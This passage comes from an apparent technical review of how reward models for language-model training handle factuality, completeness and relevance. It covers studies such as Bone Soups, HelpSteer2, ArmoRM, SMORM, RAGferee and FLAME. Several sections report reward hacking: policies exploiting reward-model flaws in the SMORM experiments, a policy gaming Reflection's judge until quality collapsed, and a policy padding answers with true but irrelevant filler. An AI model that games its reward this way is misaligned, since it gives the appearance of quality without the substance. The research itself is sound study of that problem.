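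In the selection step, Lai and colleagues discard attributes that conflict with the overall reward so that training gets a consistent signal. This can remove useful information, because an attribute reward that always agreed with the overall reward would add nothing. If the overall reward neglects omissions, a good completeness score will often disagree with it, and this method will drop the score. Disagreement can also mean that the attribute's reward model is unreliable, and a count of disagreements can't distinguish the two cases.

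### When a more accurate reward model gives a worse policy

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used QA-Feedback to test whether more accurate reward models train better policies. They saved reward models for each attribute at many stages of training, with accuracies from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness, and used them to train T5 models of three sizes. For every attribute and size, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one. If separate rewards work because narrow reward models are more accurate, the most accurate ones should have produced the best policies.

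The paper attributes this to overfitting: highly accurate reward models fit their training data too closely and guide the policy poorly on new answers. That may be right, but the evidence has several weaknesses. Wu and colleagues' reward models graded the policies, and they have the same design and training data as the most accurate models in the experiment, and roughly the same accuracy. A policy trained with one of those most accurate models should therefore have had an advantage, because a nearly identical model graded it. It did worse, which suggests that something about the training runs mattered more than the quality of the reward models' judgements.

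One possible explanation is that some policies moved further from their starting point than others. The researchers stopped a run when the policy moved too far. On factuality and completeness, the policies that scored best had moved further on average than those trained with the most accurate reward model, so they may simply have learned more from their reward. The best factuality reward model also gave higher rewards on average, which would push a policy harder.

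Picking the best of many trained policies also creates a statistical problem, because luck plays a part and the winner is more likely to come from the many models with middling accuracy than from the few with the highest. The plotted factuality scores for T5-small also reach about 0.97, well above the 0.816 that Wu and colleagues got from the much larger T5-large. A small model trained on factuality alone could get such a score by copying from the passages.

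The experiment is weak evidence that accuracy is harmful. It better supports the conclusion that accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to choose a reward model for training, which Malik and colleagues also found with a much larger and more varied set.

### Measuring the trade-offs

Users differ in how much they value completeness over brevity or caution, and retraining a policy for each user takes a lot of compute. In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to adjust the balance after training. They also measured how much the three attributes in QA-Feedback conflict, again using T5-large and Wu and colleagues' reward models.

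An earlier method, Rewarded Soups, trains one policy per attribute and then averages the policies' parameters. A user who wants 70% factuality and 30% completeness gets an average with those weights. Bone Soups instead trains each policy on a mixture, for example 70% factuality and 30% completeness for one policy and the reverse for the other. It then calculates which combination of the two gives the balance the user wants. For an 80:20 balance, it takes 1.25 times the first policy minus 0.25 times the second, since $1.25 \times 0.7 - 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.8$.

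The results show a trade-off between factuality and completeness. The two weights add up to one, so in any pair of settings, one policy has more weight on factuality and the other has more on completeness. The researchers checked whether the first policy scored higher on factuality and the second scored higher on completeness. Both were true in 98% of pairs with Rewarded Soups and 93% with the main version of Bone Soups.

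The apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues, whose factuality and completeness scores rose and fell together, arises because they were changing the weight on relevance. When irrelevance is penalized less, a policy can quote more from the passages, which helps both scores. When the choice is between factuality and completeness, raising one score lowers the other.

Relevance and completeness appear to conflict more strongly than factuality and completeness do. Across the merged policies, the average squared distance between the scores of neighbouring weight settings was 0.11 to 0.14 for relevance and completeness, and 0.02 to 0.05 for factuality and completeness. The distance is larger when shifting the weights changes the scores more, although it also depends on the scale of each score. Xie and colleagues explain that a complete answer is likely to include some irrelevant material, while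 a strictly relevant one may be too narrow. The training curves from Wu and colleagues fit such a conflict, since relevance rose and completeness fell for the first 250 steps, and then both reversed.

Some of this conflict comes from the reward models rather than from the attributes. All 20 of the relevance model's mistakes that Wu and colleagues examined concerned background information. The completeness model learned from corrected answers that include such background, so the two models give conflicting rewards for the same sentences. An answer to the Great Lakes question that names all five lakes and nothing else is both complete and relevant, so a better definition of what an answer should include could reduce the trade-off.

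Bone Soups gave better combinations of scores than Rewarded Soups for all three pairs of attributes. A policy trained mainly on factuality, with some weight on the other two attributes, also scored higher on factuality than one trained on factuality alone. The researchers suggest that several reward models can correct one another's mistakes. A simpler explanation is that the policy with several rewards trained for longer, because the single-reward policy moved away from its starting point faster and reached the limit at which training stopped. Both explanations may be true. In either case, a developer who cares only about factuality may still do better with more than one reward.

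A follow-up paper, *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), repeats these question-answering results and adds a proof for a simplified case. If each reward falls with the square of the distance from its own best policy, merging policies trained on mixtures of rewards beats merging single-reward policies for at least the middle 71% of possible weightings. The paper's main addition is a second model that steers the policy's choice of each word. This improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's results on assistant and summary tasks, but the researchers didn't test it on question answering, so it provides no new evidence on factuality and completeness there.

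Neither study used human evaluators. GPT-4 evaluations confirmed the advantage of Bone Soups in factuality and relevance, but the completeness results come only from Wu and colleagues' completeness model.

### From T5 to current models

All the question-answering results in this line of work come from one dataset, one family of small policies and, for the attributes, one set of reward models or close copies of them. They therefore provide less independent confirmation than the same number of unrelated studies would. If the completeness model wrongly treats background as necessary information, for example, that error affects every one of these studies.

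Current models are unlikely to gain as much from separate rewards as T5-large did. T5-large often made crude errors, such as answering with a random name from the passages, and the factuality model caught more than 80% of the errors in direct answers. The factuality model did worse on sentences that rephrased the passages, as newer models usually do. Wu and colleagues didn't use their reward models to grade ChatGPT, because models trained on T5's answers might not work on ChatGPT's. Their overall reward model was also right just 57% of the time. A current developer would start with a much better one, which leaves less room for separate rewards to improve on it.

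Answers have also grown longer. Those in QA-Feedback average about 100 tokens, or a few sentences, so a single score at the end still gives a fair idea of where an error is. In a 3,000-token answer, one false sentence is much harder to locate from a final score, so feedback on each sentence could help more than it did on QA-Feedback.

The incentive to add filler doesn't depend on model size, and a stronger policy will probably learn to add it sooner. T5-large had a 200-token limit to stop the filler.

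## Attribute scores in one model, and better data for a single score

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each attribute. A design that needs less computation gives one reward model several outputs, so it reads the question and answer once and returns a score for each attribute. To train it, developers need answers that people or AI judges have rated on every attribute. HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker Nvidia, is a common source of human ratings.

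### Correctness and completeness in one rating

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate answers to prompts that mostly came from real ChatGPT conversations. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best for each answer, and they and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations.

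Their reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that returns five numbers. Training minimises the squared difference between each predicted rating $\hat r_k$ and the human rating $r_k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(\hat r_k(x,y) - r_k\big)^2$$

This is regression, and unlike Bradley-Terry training it gives scores a fixed meaning. A predicted rating of 3 for helpfulness means "mostly helpful".

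In the annotators' guidelines, the full name of the second attribute is "Correctness/Completeness". The table paraphrases its scale.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Entirely correct, with no necessary details missing |
| 3 | Mostly correct, with a small amount of missing information and nothing false or misleading |
| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information, perhaps with missing details or minor inventions |
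| 1 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 0 | Completely wrong or irrelevant |

Answer A, with four correct lakes and Champlain, fits the description of a 2. Answer B, with two correct lakes, fits none of the descriptions well. It contains nothing false, but it omits three of the five lakes, which is more than "a small amount". An annotator might reasonably give it a 2 or a 1. If both answers get a 2, the rating doesn't show that A contains a false claim and B omits most of the lakes.

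Annotators also distinguished incorrect information from missing key information by ticking separate boxes, but the reward model learns only from the five ratings. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same five attributes. It trains a language model to predict how GPT-5.4 will rate its answers on them, and part of the reward is the average rating for helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

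### What a correlation of 0.94 shows

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each attribute and helpfulness, both in HelpSteer2 and in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. A correlation of 1 means that the two ratings rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
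| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Answer length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

An answer's correctness rating alone predicted its helpfulness rating with a typical error of about 0.4 points, so these annotators seldom called an answer helpful if they considered it wrong or incomplete. They also gave little credit for length, unlike the experts in the study by Xu and colleagues.

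But the figure can't show whether false claims or omissions lowered the helpfulness ratings, since the correctness rating covers both. The same annotators also gave both ratings, so an error they overlooked would leave both high. And the figure covers all the answers, from very bad to very good. Two ratings can agree closely across that range and still differ on the close comparisons that are common in training.

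Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a stronger predictor because newer models nearly always write coherently, which leaves factuality as the main difference between answers. Another possible reason is that HelpSteer had one annotator per answer and HelpSteer2 had at least three. Averaging several ratings removes some random error, which alone could raise the correlation.

The researchers ranked answers by a weighted sum of the five predictions. For their reward model based on Llama 3 70B, the weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. They chose the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, so the scores on that benchmark are somewhat inflated. Even so, for a larger reward model with 340 billion parameters, the helpfulness prediction alone scored only 1.0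 point lower than the weighted sum.

The training results are more surprising. The table shows results from two tests of a 70-billion-parameter policy. In MT Bench, GPT-4 Turbo grades answers from 1 to 10. The version of TruthfulQA used here measures how much probability the policy assigns to the true options in multiple-choice questions.

| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.96 | 0.603 |
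| Direct preference optimization on human helpfulness ratings | 8.04 | 0.632 |
| The same, then a second round on pairs ranked by the reward model | 8.09 | 0.633 |
| Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores | 8.13 | 0.563 |

Training on the helpfulness ratings alone improved the TruthfulQA score, which the researchers attribute to the correlation between helpfulness and correctness. After reinforcement learning, the TruthfulQA score fell well below its starting point while the MT Bench grade rose, even though the reward gave correctness the largest weight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, in which case the policy may have become worse at that format without becoming less truthful.

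### Ratings followed by preferences

The HelpSteer2 annotators had also chosen the better answer in each pair and said how much better it was. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released these choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and used them to compare reward models trained on ratings with models trained on preferences for the same answers.

The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer.

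To use the strength of a preference $m$ (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better", 3 for "much better"), the researchers multiplied the usual loss by it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair with a strong preference then counts as much as three pairs with a slight one. All the reward models below started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Training labels | RewardBench |
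|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated parameters | 94.1 |

In the last row, the researchers moved the model's parameters further in the direction that preference training had already taken them. Combining ratings with preferences worked better than using either alone, but the best combination used only one of the five ratings, overall helpfulness. Dropping the other four raised the score by 0.6 points and removed the need for a rule to combine the ratings.

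That difference is small enough to be chance on a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs. RewardBench also covers chat, safety and reasoning, and none of its four categories isolates factuality or completeness. The result is evidence that the extra ratings didn't help a reward model rank answers by overall quality. A model trained on all five might still be better at detecting false claims.

The best policy trained with the final reward model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, up from 55.7 for the starting model. Its MT Bench answers became 27% longer. Wang and colleagues think the added text is useful because the policy also did well on a test that corrects for length. That test also measures preference, so it can't show how many of the added claims were true or relevant.

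### ArmoRM's 19 scores

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that returns 19 labelled scores. It is meant to show developers why the model prefers an answer. If 60% of the overall score came from length, for example, developers could notice this and change the weights.

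The labels come from eight existing datasets. Five scores predict the ratings in the original HelpSteer, including its correctness rating. Five more predict GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, which include truthfulness and honesty. The other nine cover safety, overall quality and five aspects of answers about code. None of the 19 scores measures completeness alone. Several are near-duplicates, such as correctness and truthfulness, but the researchers kept them separate because different judges had rated them under different instructions.

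The researchers started with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and froze it, so its internal representation of an answer could no longer change. They then trained only a final layer, which calculates each attribute score as a weighted sum of the numbers in that representation. The attribute scores can therefore use only information that the reward model already encoded. If training on overall preferences had removed some sign of a missing fact from the representation, the final layer could not recover it.

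A second small network, the gate, reads the question and gives each attribute a weight $g_i(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big]$$

The gate lets ArmoRM give more weight to safety for a dangerous request and to correctness for a mathematics problem. The weights depend only on the question, so the gate can't give truthfulness more weight when an answer contains an obvious error. It learned to set the weights from about a million overall preferences. If the people and AI judges who gave those preferences undervalued accuracy on some kind of question, the gate would tend to learn a low weight for it.

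The term with $\lambda_i$ corrects a bias towards length. Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the term subtracts enough of the verbosity score from each one to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on UltraFeedback. This should reduce the reward for padding. But if complete answers also tend to receive higher verbosity scores, the correction reduces the reward for completeness too.

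ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from. The largest gains were in difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). Some of this improvement may come from new training data, which included 80,000 pairs about steps in mathematical reasoning. A fairer comparison would train the single-score model on the same data.

### Do the scores match their labels?

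ArmoRM's benchmark results cover its final score. Developers who want to diagnose an answer also need the individual scores to measure what their names suggest. An informal audit in 2026 tested this by checking how often each score was higher for the answer that people preferred. It counted a score as valid if this happened at least 65% of the time and the difference was meaningful and statistically significant.

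The results varied greatly with the test data. By the audit's count, 1 of the 19 scores was valid on 800 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies, 17 on RewardBench, and 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2. The audit also included targeted pairs built from HelpSteer2, in which human ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one point on the others. The table shows the five attributes that ArmoRM shares with HelpSteer2.

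| Score | Anthropic pairs | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The audit concludes that the scores work when the test isolates the right attribute. The evidence for this is strong for verbosity but weak for correctness, where isolating the attribute raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.5% (guessing would give 50%). The correctness score, which matters most for factual questions, misjudged more than a third of the pairs in which people saw a large difference.

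The poor results on Anthropic's data are less alarming than they look. There is no reason to expect a verbosity score to predict which answer people prefer, so a result of 39% doesn't mean the score is mislabeled. The 800 pairs also came from the start of a file that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When people choose the safer of two replies to a dangerous request, they often reject the more helpful one, and an accurate helpfulness score would be higher for the reply they rejected.

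The audit also has more basic flaws. Four of the five attributes in the table fall below 65% on overall preferences in HelpSteer2, which conflicts with the count of 18 valid scores. Some of the audit's labels, such as "engagement" and "depth", aren't among the 19 attributes that Wang and colleagues list, so some scores may have the wrong names. HelpSteer2 is also not fully independent of ArmoRM, which was trained on the first HelpSteer, a dataset with similar guidelines.

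It also reports that ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94 across 1,600 answers. In the HelpSteer ratings that ArmoRM learned from, the correlation was 0.85. The two figures come from different answers and formulas, but they suggest that the model separates these attributes no better than the annotators did, and perhaps less well. A developer who raises the weight on "correctness" may in practice be raising the weight on general quality.

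The audit also trained probes on ArmoRM's internal representation to predict whether each score would be above or below its median, and they were right 74% to 92% of the time. This is little evidence that the labels are right, because each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that representation, so a probe would succeed even if every label were wrong.

*reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for examining reward models and uses it to follow pairs of answers through the layers of ArmoRM and of a Skywork model with a single score. For each pair, it reports the layer at which the gap between the two answers first reached half its final size. In the Skywork model, this happened about 90% of the way through, whichever attribute the pair was meant to test. In ArmoRM, the layer was earlier and varied much more, and pairs testing correctness reached the halfway point earliest on average.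 ArmoRM seems to process different kinds of comparison differently, but the experiment doesn't test whether its correctness score is right.

### Training both kinds of score together

ArmoRM's attribute layer couldn't change the frozen model beneath it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, let attribute ratings and preferences shape the same representation. Their model, SMORM, turns each question and answer into a list of numbers $f(x,y)$. One output converts that list into a preference score, and another converts it into attribute scores. Training adds the two losses together:

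$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f(x,y_r)\big) + \big\lVert W_M^\top f(x',y') - \mathbf{r} \big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second is regression on the attribute ratings $\mathbf{r}$. The two terms can use different questions and answers, which is practical because good attribute ratings are much scarcer than preferences. After training, developers can use the preference score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both.

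The paper's main theorem concerns an answer with a high preference score. It proves that, once training has converged, such an answer can't have a very low average attribute score:

$$\text{average attribute score} \;\geq\; c \times \text{preference score} - \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that depend on the data and the representation. The proof assumes, among other things, that the attribute ratings taken together don't conflict with the preferences, which is plausible because people usually prefer answers they rate highly. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why the preference score alone works about as well as the average of both outputs.

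For factuality, the guarantee is weak. If $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a preference score of 6 guarantees an average attribute score of at least 2. With the five HelpSteer2 attributes, an answer could meet this by scoring 0 for correctness and 2.5 for each of the others, including verbosity. The theorem concerns the model's predicted scores, so it doesn't protect against errors that the model fails to detect. And if $\varepsilon$ is large or $c$ is close to zero, the guarantee is useless in practice.

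According to a second theorem, joint training makes both kinds of score more accurate than training either alone, given enough data. Benchmark results are consistent with this. Training the small Gemma 2B model jointly on 40,000 preferences and HelpSteer2 raised the preference score's result on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, joint training raised the attribute scores' result from 66.0 to 79.9. But the jointly trained models learned from both datasets, while the models they were compared with learned from only one, so the additional data could explain part of the improvement.

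The experiments on reward hacking are better controlled on this point. In reward hacking, a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. This is more likely when the policy and the reward model are trained on different questions, so Zhang and colleagues took the two sets from different sources. They trained the reward models on 80,000 Skywork preferences. In the Gemma experiments, they used HelpSteer2 ratings only for answers that were also in the Skywork data, so SMORM received extra labels but no extra answers.

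They then trained a Gemma 2B policy on 20,000 questions from another collection. In a separate test, they had each reward model pick the best of up to 405 answers. As the reference for true quality, they used a larger reward model trained on preferences from the same collection as the questions.

With reward models based on Gemma 2B, SMORM's choices improved steadily in both tests, as scored by the reference model, and it beat every rival. One rival, GRM, improved the policy in training but chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. ODIN, which scores quality and length separately, showed the opposite pattern, so correcting for length alone was evidently not enough. Averaging separately trained preference and attribute models helped in some respects, but the average was worse than the ordinary preference model at picking the best answer. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute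 model.

When the reward models used the larger Mistral model, the ordinary preference model and GRM showed no clear sign of reward hacking on unfamiliar questions. SMORM still did better, and its lead was wider than on familiar questions.

These results suggest that attribute ratings can make a single preference score more robust, even if developers ignore the attribute scores afterwards. However, the experiments measured true quality with another model of overall preference, so a policy that added plausible false claims could still score well. The experiments also don't show that separate attribute ratings are necessary. In HelpSteer2-Preference, training on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences gave the best result, so SMORM might gain as much from one overall rating as from five.

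### Comparisons with a known fault

Another remedy is to keep the single score but change the comparisons used to train the reward model. If the rejected answer in each pair has a known fault, the model has a better chance of learning to recognize that fault. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues built such pairs in *RAGferee* for answers based on retrieved documents.

They started with MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions with relevant passages, and selected a sample that was balanced by topic, difficulty, popularity and how quickly the answer goes out of date. Several open language models answered each question from its documents. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled each answer for whether it addressed the question and whether the documents supported it. Simple rules then produced the pairs:

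- If the documents contain the answer, the chosen reply addresses the question and is faithful to them. The rejected reply either fails to address the question or makes unsupported claims.
- If the documents lack the answer, the chosen reply says so, and the rejected reply attempts an answer anyway.

The researchers also balanced the pairs by which model had written the chosen and rejected replies, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising a particular model's style. They trained ordinary single-score reward models on 4,000 pairs. The best of these scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, compared with 59.7% for the best existing reward model they tested, which was trained on 80,000 general preferences. Both models give each answer one score, so guessing would get 50%.

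| Test set | Skywork, 27 billion parameters | RAGferee, 24 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining when there is no answer | 23.2% | 81.6% | +58.4 |
| Answering when there is one | 88.8% | 92.4% | +3.6 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8% | 87.2% | +10.4 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2% | 75.6% | +14.4 |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4% | 65.6% | +1.2 |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7% | 65.3% | −4.4 |
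| Conciseness, questions | 43.5% | 76.5% | +33.0 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6% | 57.0% | +7.4 |
| Overall | 59.7% | 75.2% | +15.5 |

Two of the eight sets, declining to answer and conciseness in questions, account for about three-quarters of the overall gain. Faithfulness also clearly improved, but completeness hardly changed for questions and got worse for summaries.

This pattern fits how RAGferee built its pairs. It selected for faithfulness and for declining when appropriate, but no rule rejected an answer for omitting some required facts. A reply that named only two of the Great Lakes could count as addressing the question. The reward model therefore learned to recognize the faults in its training pairs but got little help with omissions. Pairs in which the rejected answer is faithful but lacks a required fact might help, though RAGferee didn't test this.

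The documents mattered as much as the choice of pairs. When the researchers trained the same models on the same kinds of pairs but left out the documents, scores fell from 70–75% to 52–57%. A label that marks one answer as unfaithful is of little use if the model isn't given the documents the answer should be faithful to. RAGferee's gains may not carry over to questions without supplied documents, where a reward model has to rely on what it learned in training.

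### Nine attributes and one verdict

The AI company Reflection combined several of these ideas to train Beam, a language model it described in 2026. Its principles for Beam rank safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first, accuracy and following instructions second, and helpfulness third. Accuracy includes factuality, faithfulness and appropriate confidence. Comprehensiveness is part of helpfulness, so completeness ranks below accuracy.

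Some of the training targets accuracy directly. For short factual questions, a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0.5 and a wrong answer scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. This training reduced wrong answers without teaching Beam new facts. For questions about long documents, one judge checks every claim against the documents, and another checks whether the answer addresses every part of the request.

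For open-ended conversation, Reflection's annotators rate answers from 1 to 5 on nine attributes: safety, correctness, following constraints, understanding the user's intent, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. Correctness concerns accuracy and confidence, while coverage concerns whether the answer addresses every relevant part of the request in enough depth. HelpSteer2 combines these two in a single rating. Tangents, filler and repetition lower the focus rating.

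Although the nine ratings have separate definitions, they tended to rise and fall together. A statistical analysis found one dominant quality factor, which correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Reflection treats this as support for using a single preference score. It could also mean that annotators' general impressions affected all their ratings, as Hosking and colleagues suspected had happened with their own annotators.

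The weight people gave each attribute also changed during development. Coverage mattered most when annotators compared early, weaker versions of the model, but as the answers improved, it mattered less and focus mattered more. A reward model trained only on the early comparisons would keep rewarding extra material after people had stopped wanting it. Reflection therefore collected new ratings on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks and used them to recalibrate its judges.

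During reinforcement learning, an AI judge compared each new answer with a fixed reference answer, called an anchor. It considered all nine attributes but returned one verdict on a five-step scale from "strongly disfavored" to "strongly favored", which was converted to a reward between 0 and 1. The judge still preferred longer answers, so Reflection subtracted a penalty for length. Two further checks lowered the reward when an answer included unnecessary content or withheld content, for example by asking a question instead of answering. Reflection needed several attempts to design this reward, and in the first, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the judge.

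With the final version, human raters preferred Beam to GLM-5.2, another open model, 56.3% of the time. Reflection's automatic judge had predicted 56.5%. This close match is good evidence that the judge matched people's overall preferences, but those preferences don't show how much of the improvement came from correctness or coverage.

Reflection also checked the anchors for accuracy. It generated several candidates for each prompt and used the first to pass both a claim-by-claim fact check and a check that its information was current. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed. With an accurate anchor, a policy can't win just by being less wrong than a poor alternative. But the claim-by-claim check covers only the anchor, so a false claim in Beam's answer lowers the reward only if the judge notices it.

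## Rewards that check claims and required points

Developers can check every answer the policy writes, rather than only the anchors as Reflection did, and use the share of its claims that are supported, or the share of required points it covers, as part of the reward. This method no longer relies on a judge to notice errors while forming an overall impression. But the policy can exploit whatever the checks fail to measure.

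### FLAME: a second ranking for precision

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first measured how ordinary training affects factuality. They trained the language model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers, then applied direct preference optimization to pairs of answers that the model itself had ranked for overall quality. The table shows FActScore results for biographies, with their own method in the last row.

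| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage, given five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After training on human-written answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After preference training on overall quality | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

An AI judge preferred the preference-trained model's answers 73% of the time, but about 70% of the claims that preference training added to the biographies were unsupported. Lin and colleagues suspect that a single reward gives factuality too little weight. The evidence is mixed, because most of the drop in precision came from the earlier stage, which used no reward, and preference training raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6% on Alpaca Fact, a set of 241 fact-seeking requests.

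A smaller experiment helps explain the earlier drop. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with 55.4% precision when given retrieved documents, compared with 39.1% without them. But training the model on the document-based biographies resulted in 35.7% precision, lower than the 37.9% from training it on its own biographies. Preference training with the document-based biographies as the chosen answers and the model's own as the rejected ones lowered precision to 23.5%. Preference training on only the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised it to 41.6%.

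The researchers' explanation is that the document-based biographies contained facts the model didn't know, so training encouraged it to state things it didn't know. If so, training on a comparison that correctly favours the more accurate answer can still make the policy less accurate.

FLAME therefore uses the model's own answers to fact-seeking requests in the first stage. For preference training, the model ranks several of its answers by overall quality, as before. If the request is fact-seeking, software also ranks the same answers by precision, and the most and least precise answers form a second preference pair. The researchers discard this pair if the two answers differ too much in overall quality.

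This method achieved higher precision than ordinary training on all three test sets, with no loss in overall preference (a win rate of 51.2%). The new first stage accounts for most of the gain on biographies, and the precision pairs account for about two-thirds of the gain on Alpaca Fact. Training on precision pairs without the overall ranking reduced the win rate to 40.8% and the number of supported claims per biography to 19.8.

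To test whether the second ranking had to be separate, in one variant the researchers chose the extra pairs by a weighted sum of overall quality and precision. The results were almost the same. Biography precision was 45.1%, compared with 44.9% for the separate ranking, and the win rate was 50.1%, compared with 51.7%. The improvement apparently came from measuring precision at all, rather than from keeping it separate from overall quality.

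### Adding precision, detail and relevance

FLAME checks answers once, before preference training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, check them during reinforcement learning, as the policy writes them. The policy reasons first and then answers. If the answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \ln(1+S) + \mu J$$

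The first term is nearly precision, and the second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

With plain precision, a single safe claim would get a perfect score. But with the extra 1 in the denominator, added to avoid division by zero, one true claim alone scores 1/2 = 0.50, while six true claims out of ten score 6/11 = 0.55. Another claim raises the expected first term whenever its chance of being supported exceeds the term's current value, which is 55% for the ten-claim answer. Under F1 at K, that chance only has to exceed half the current score, so riskier guesses can still raise the score.

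But the first term, like F1 at K, counts any supported claim. In the Great Lakes example, Answer A (four correct lakes and Champlain) and Answer B (two correct lakes) both score 0.67 on this term. Adding three supported filler claims raises B to 0.83, the same score as an answer naming all five lakes. The detail term is also the same for the padded B and the five-lake answer, since each has five supported claims. Only the judge's verdict can distinguish them, and Chen and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1, less than the 0.17 that the filler adds.

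They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
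| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail without the judge gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The policy had added general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, a policy answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

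Adding the judge's verdict raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. So an overall judgement, which can miss false claims, caught filler that the claim check had counted as a success. The result still depended on how much weight the reward gave to detail. With that weight at $\lambda = 0.1$, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, almost as much as winning the judge's comparison, and the win rate fell below 50% again. Chen and colleagues set the weight to zero for their main model.

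They also trained a policy by direct preference optimization on pairs of similar-length answers chosen for precision. It reached the same precision as the main model, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. This isn't a fair test of the two training methods, because they chose the pairs without considering relevance.

These are large improvements, but all the measurements are automatic, and the researchers used VeriScore for both the reward and the test scores. They used different language models for the two, but acknowledge that the policy may still have learned VeriScore's quirks. The experiment measures detail rather than completeness. The checks also take a lot of computing power. The researchers cut the time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds, but used 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone.

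### A checklist instead of a count

Li and colleagues' method, KLCF, rewards answers for covering lists generated from the base model's own verified claims. The main version gives a weight of 1/4 to recall on the list, 1/4 to accuracy on the listed items that the answer addresses, and 1/2 to a separate model's estimate of how many of the answer's claims are true. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

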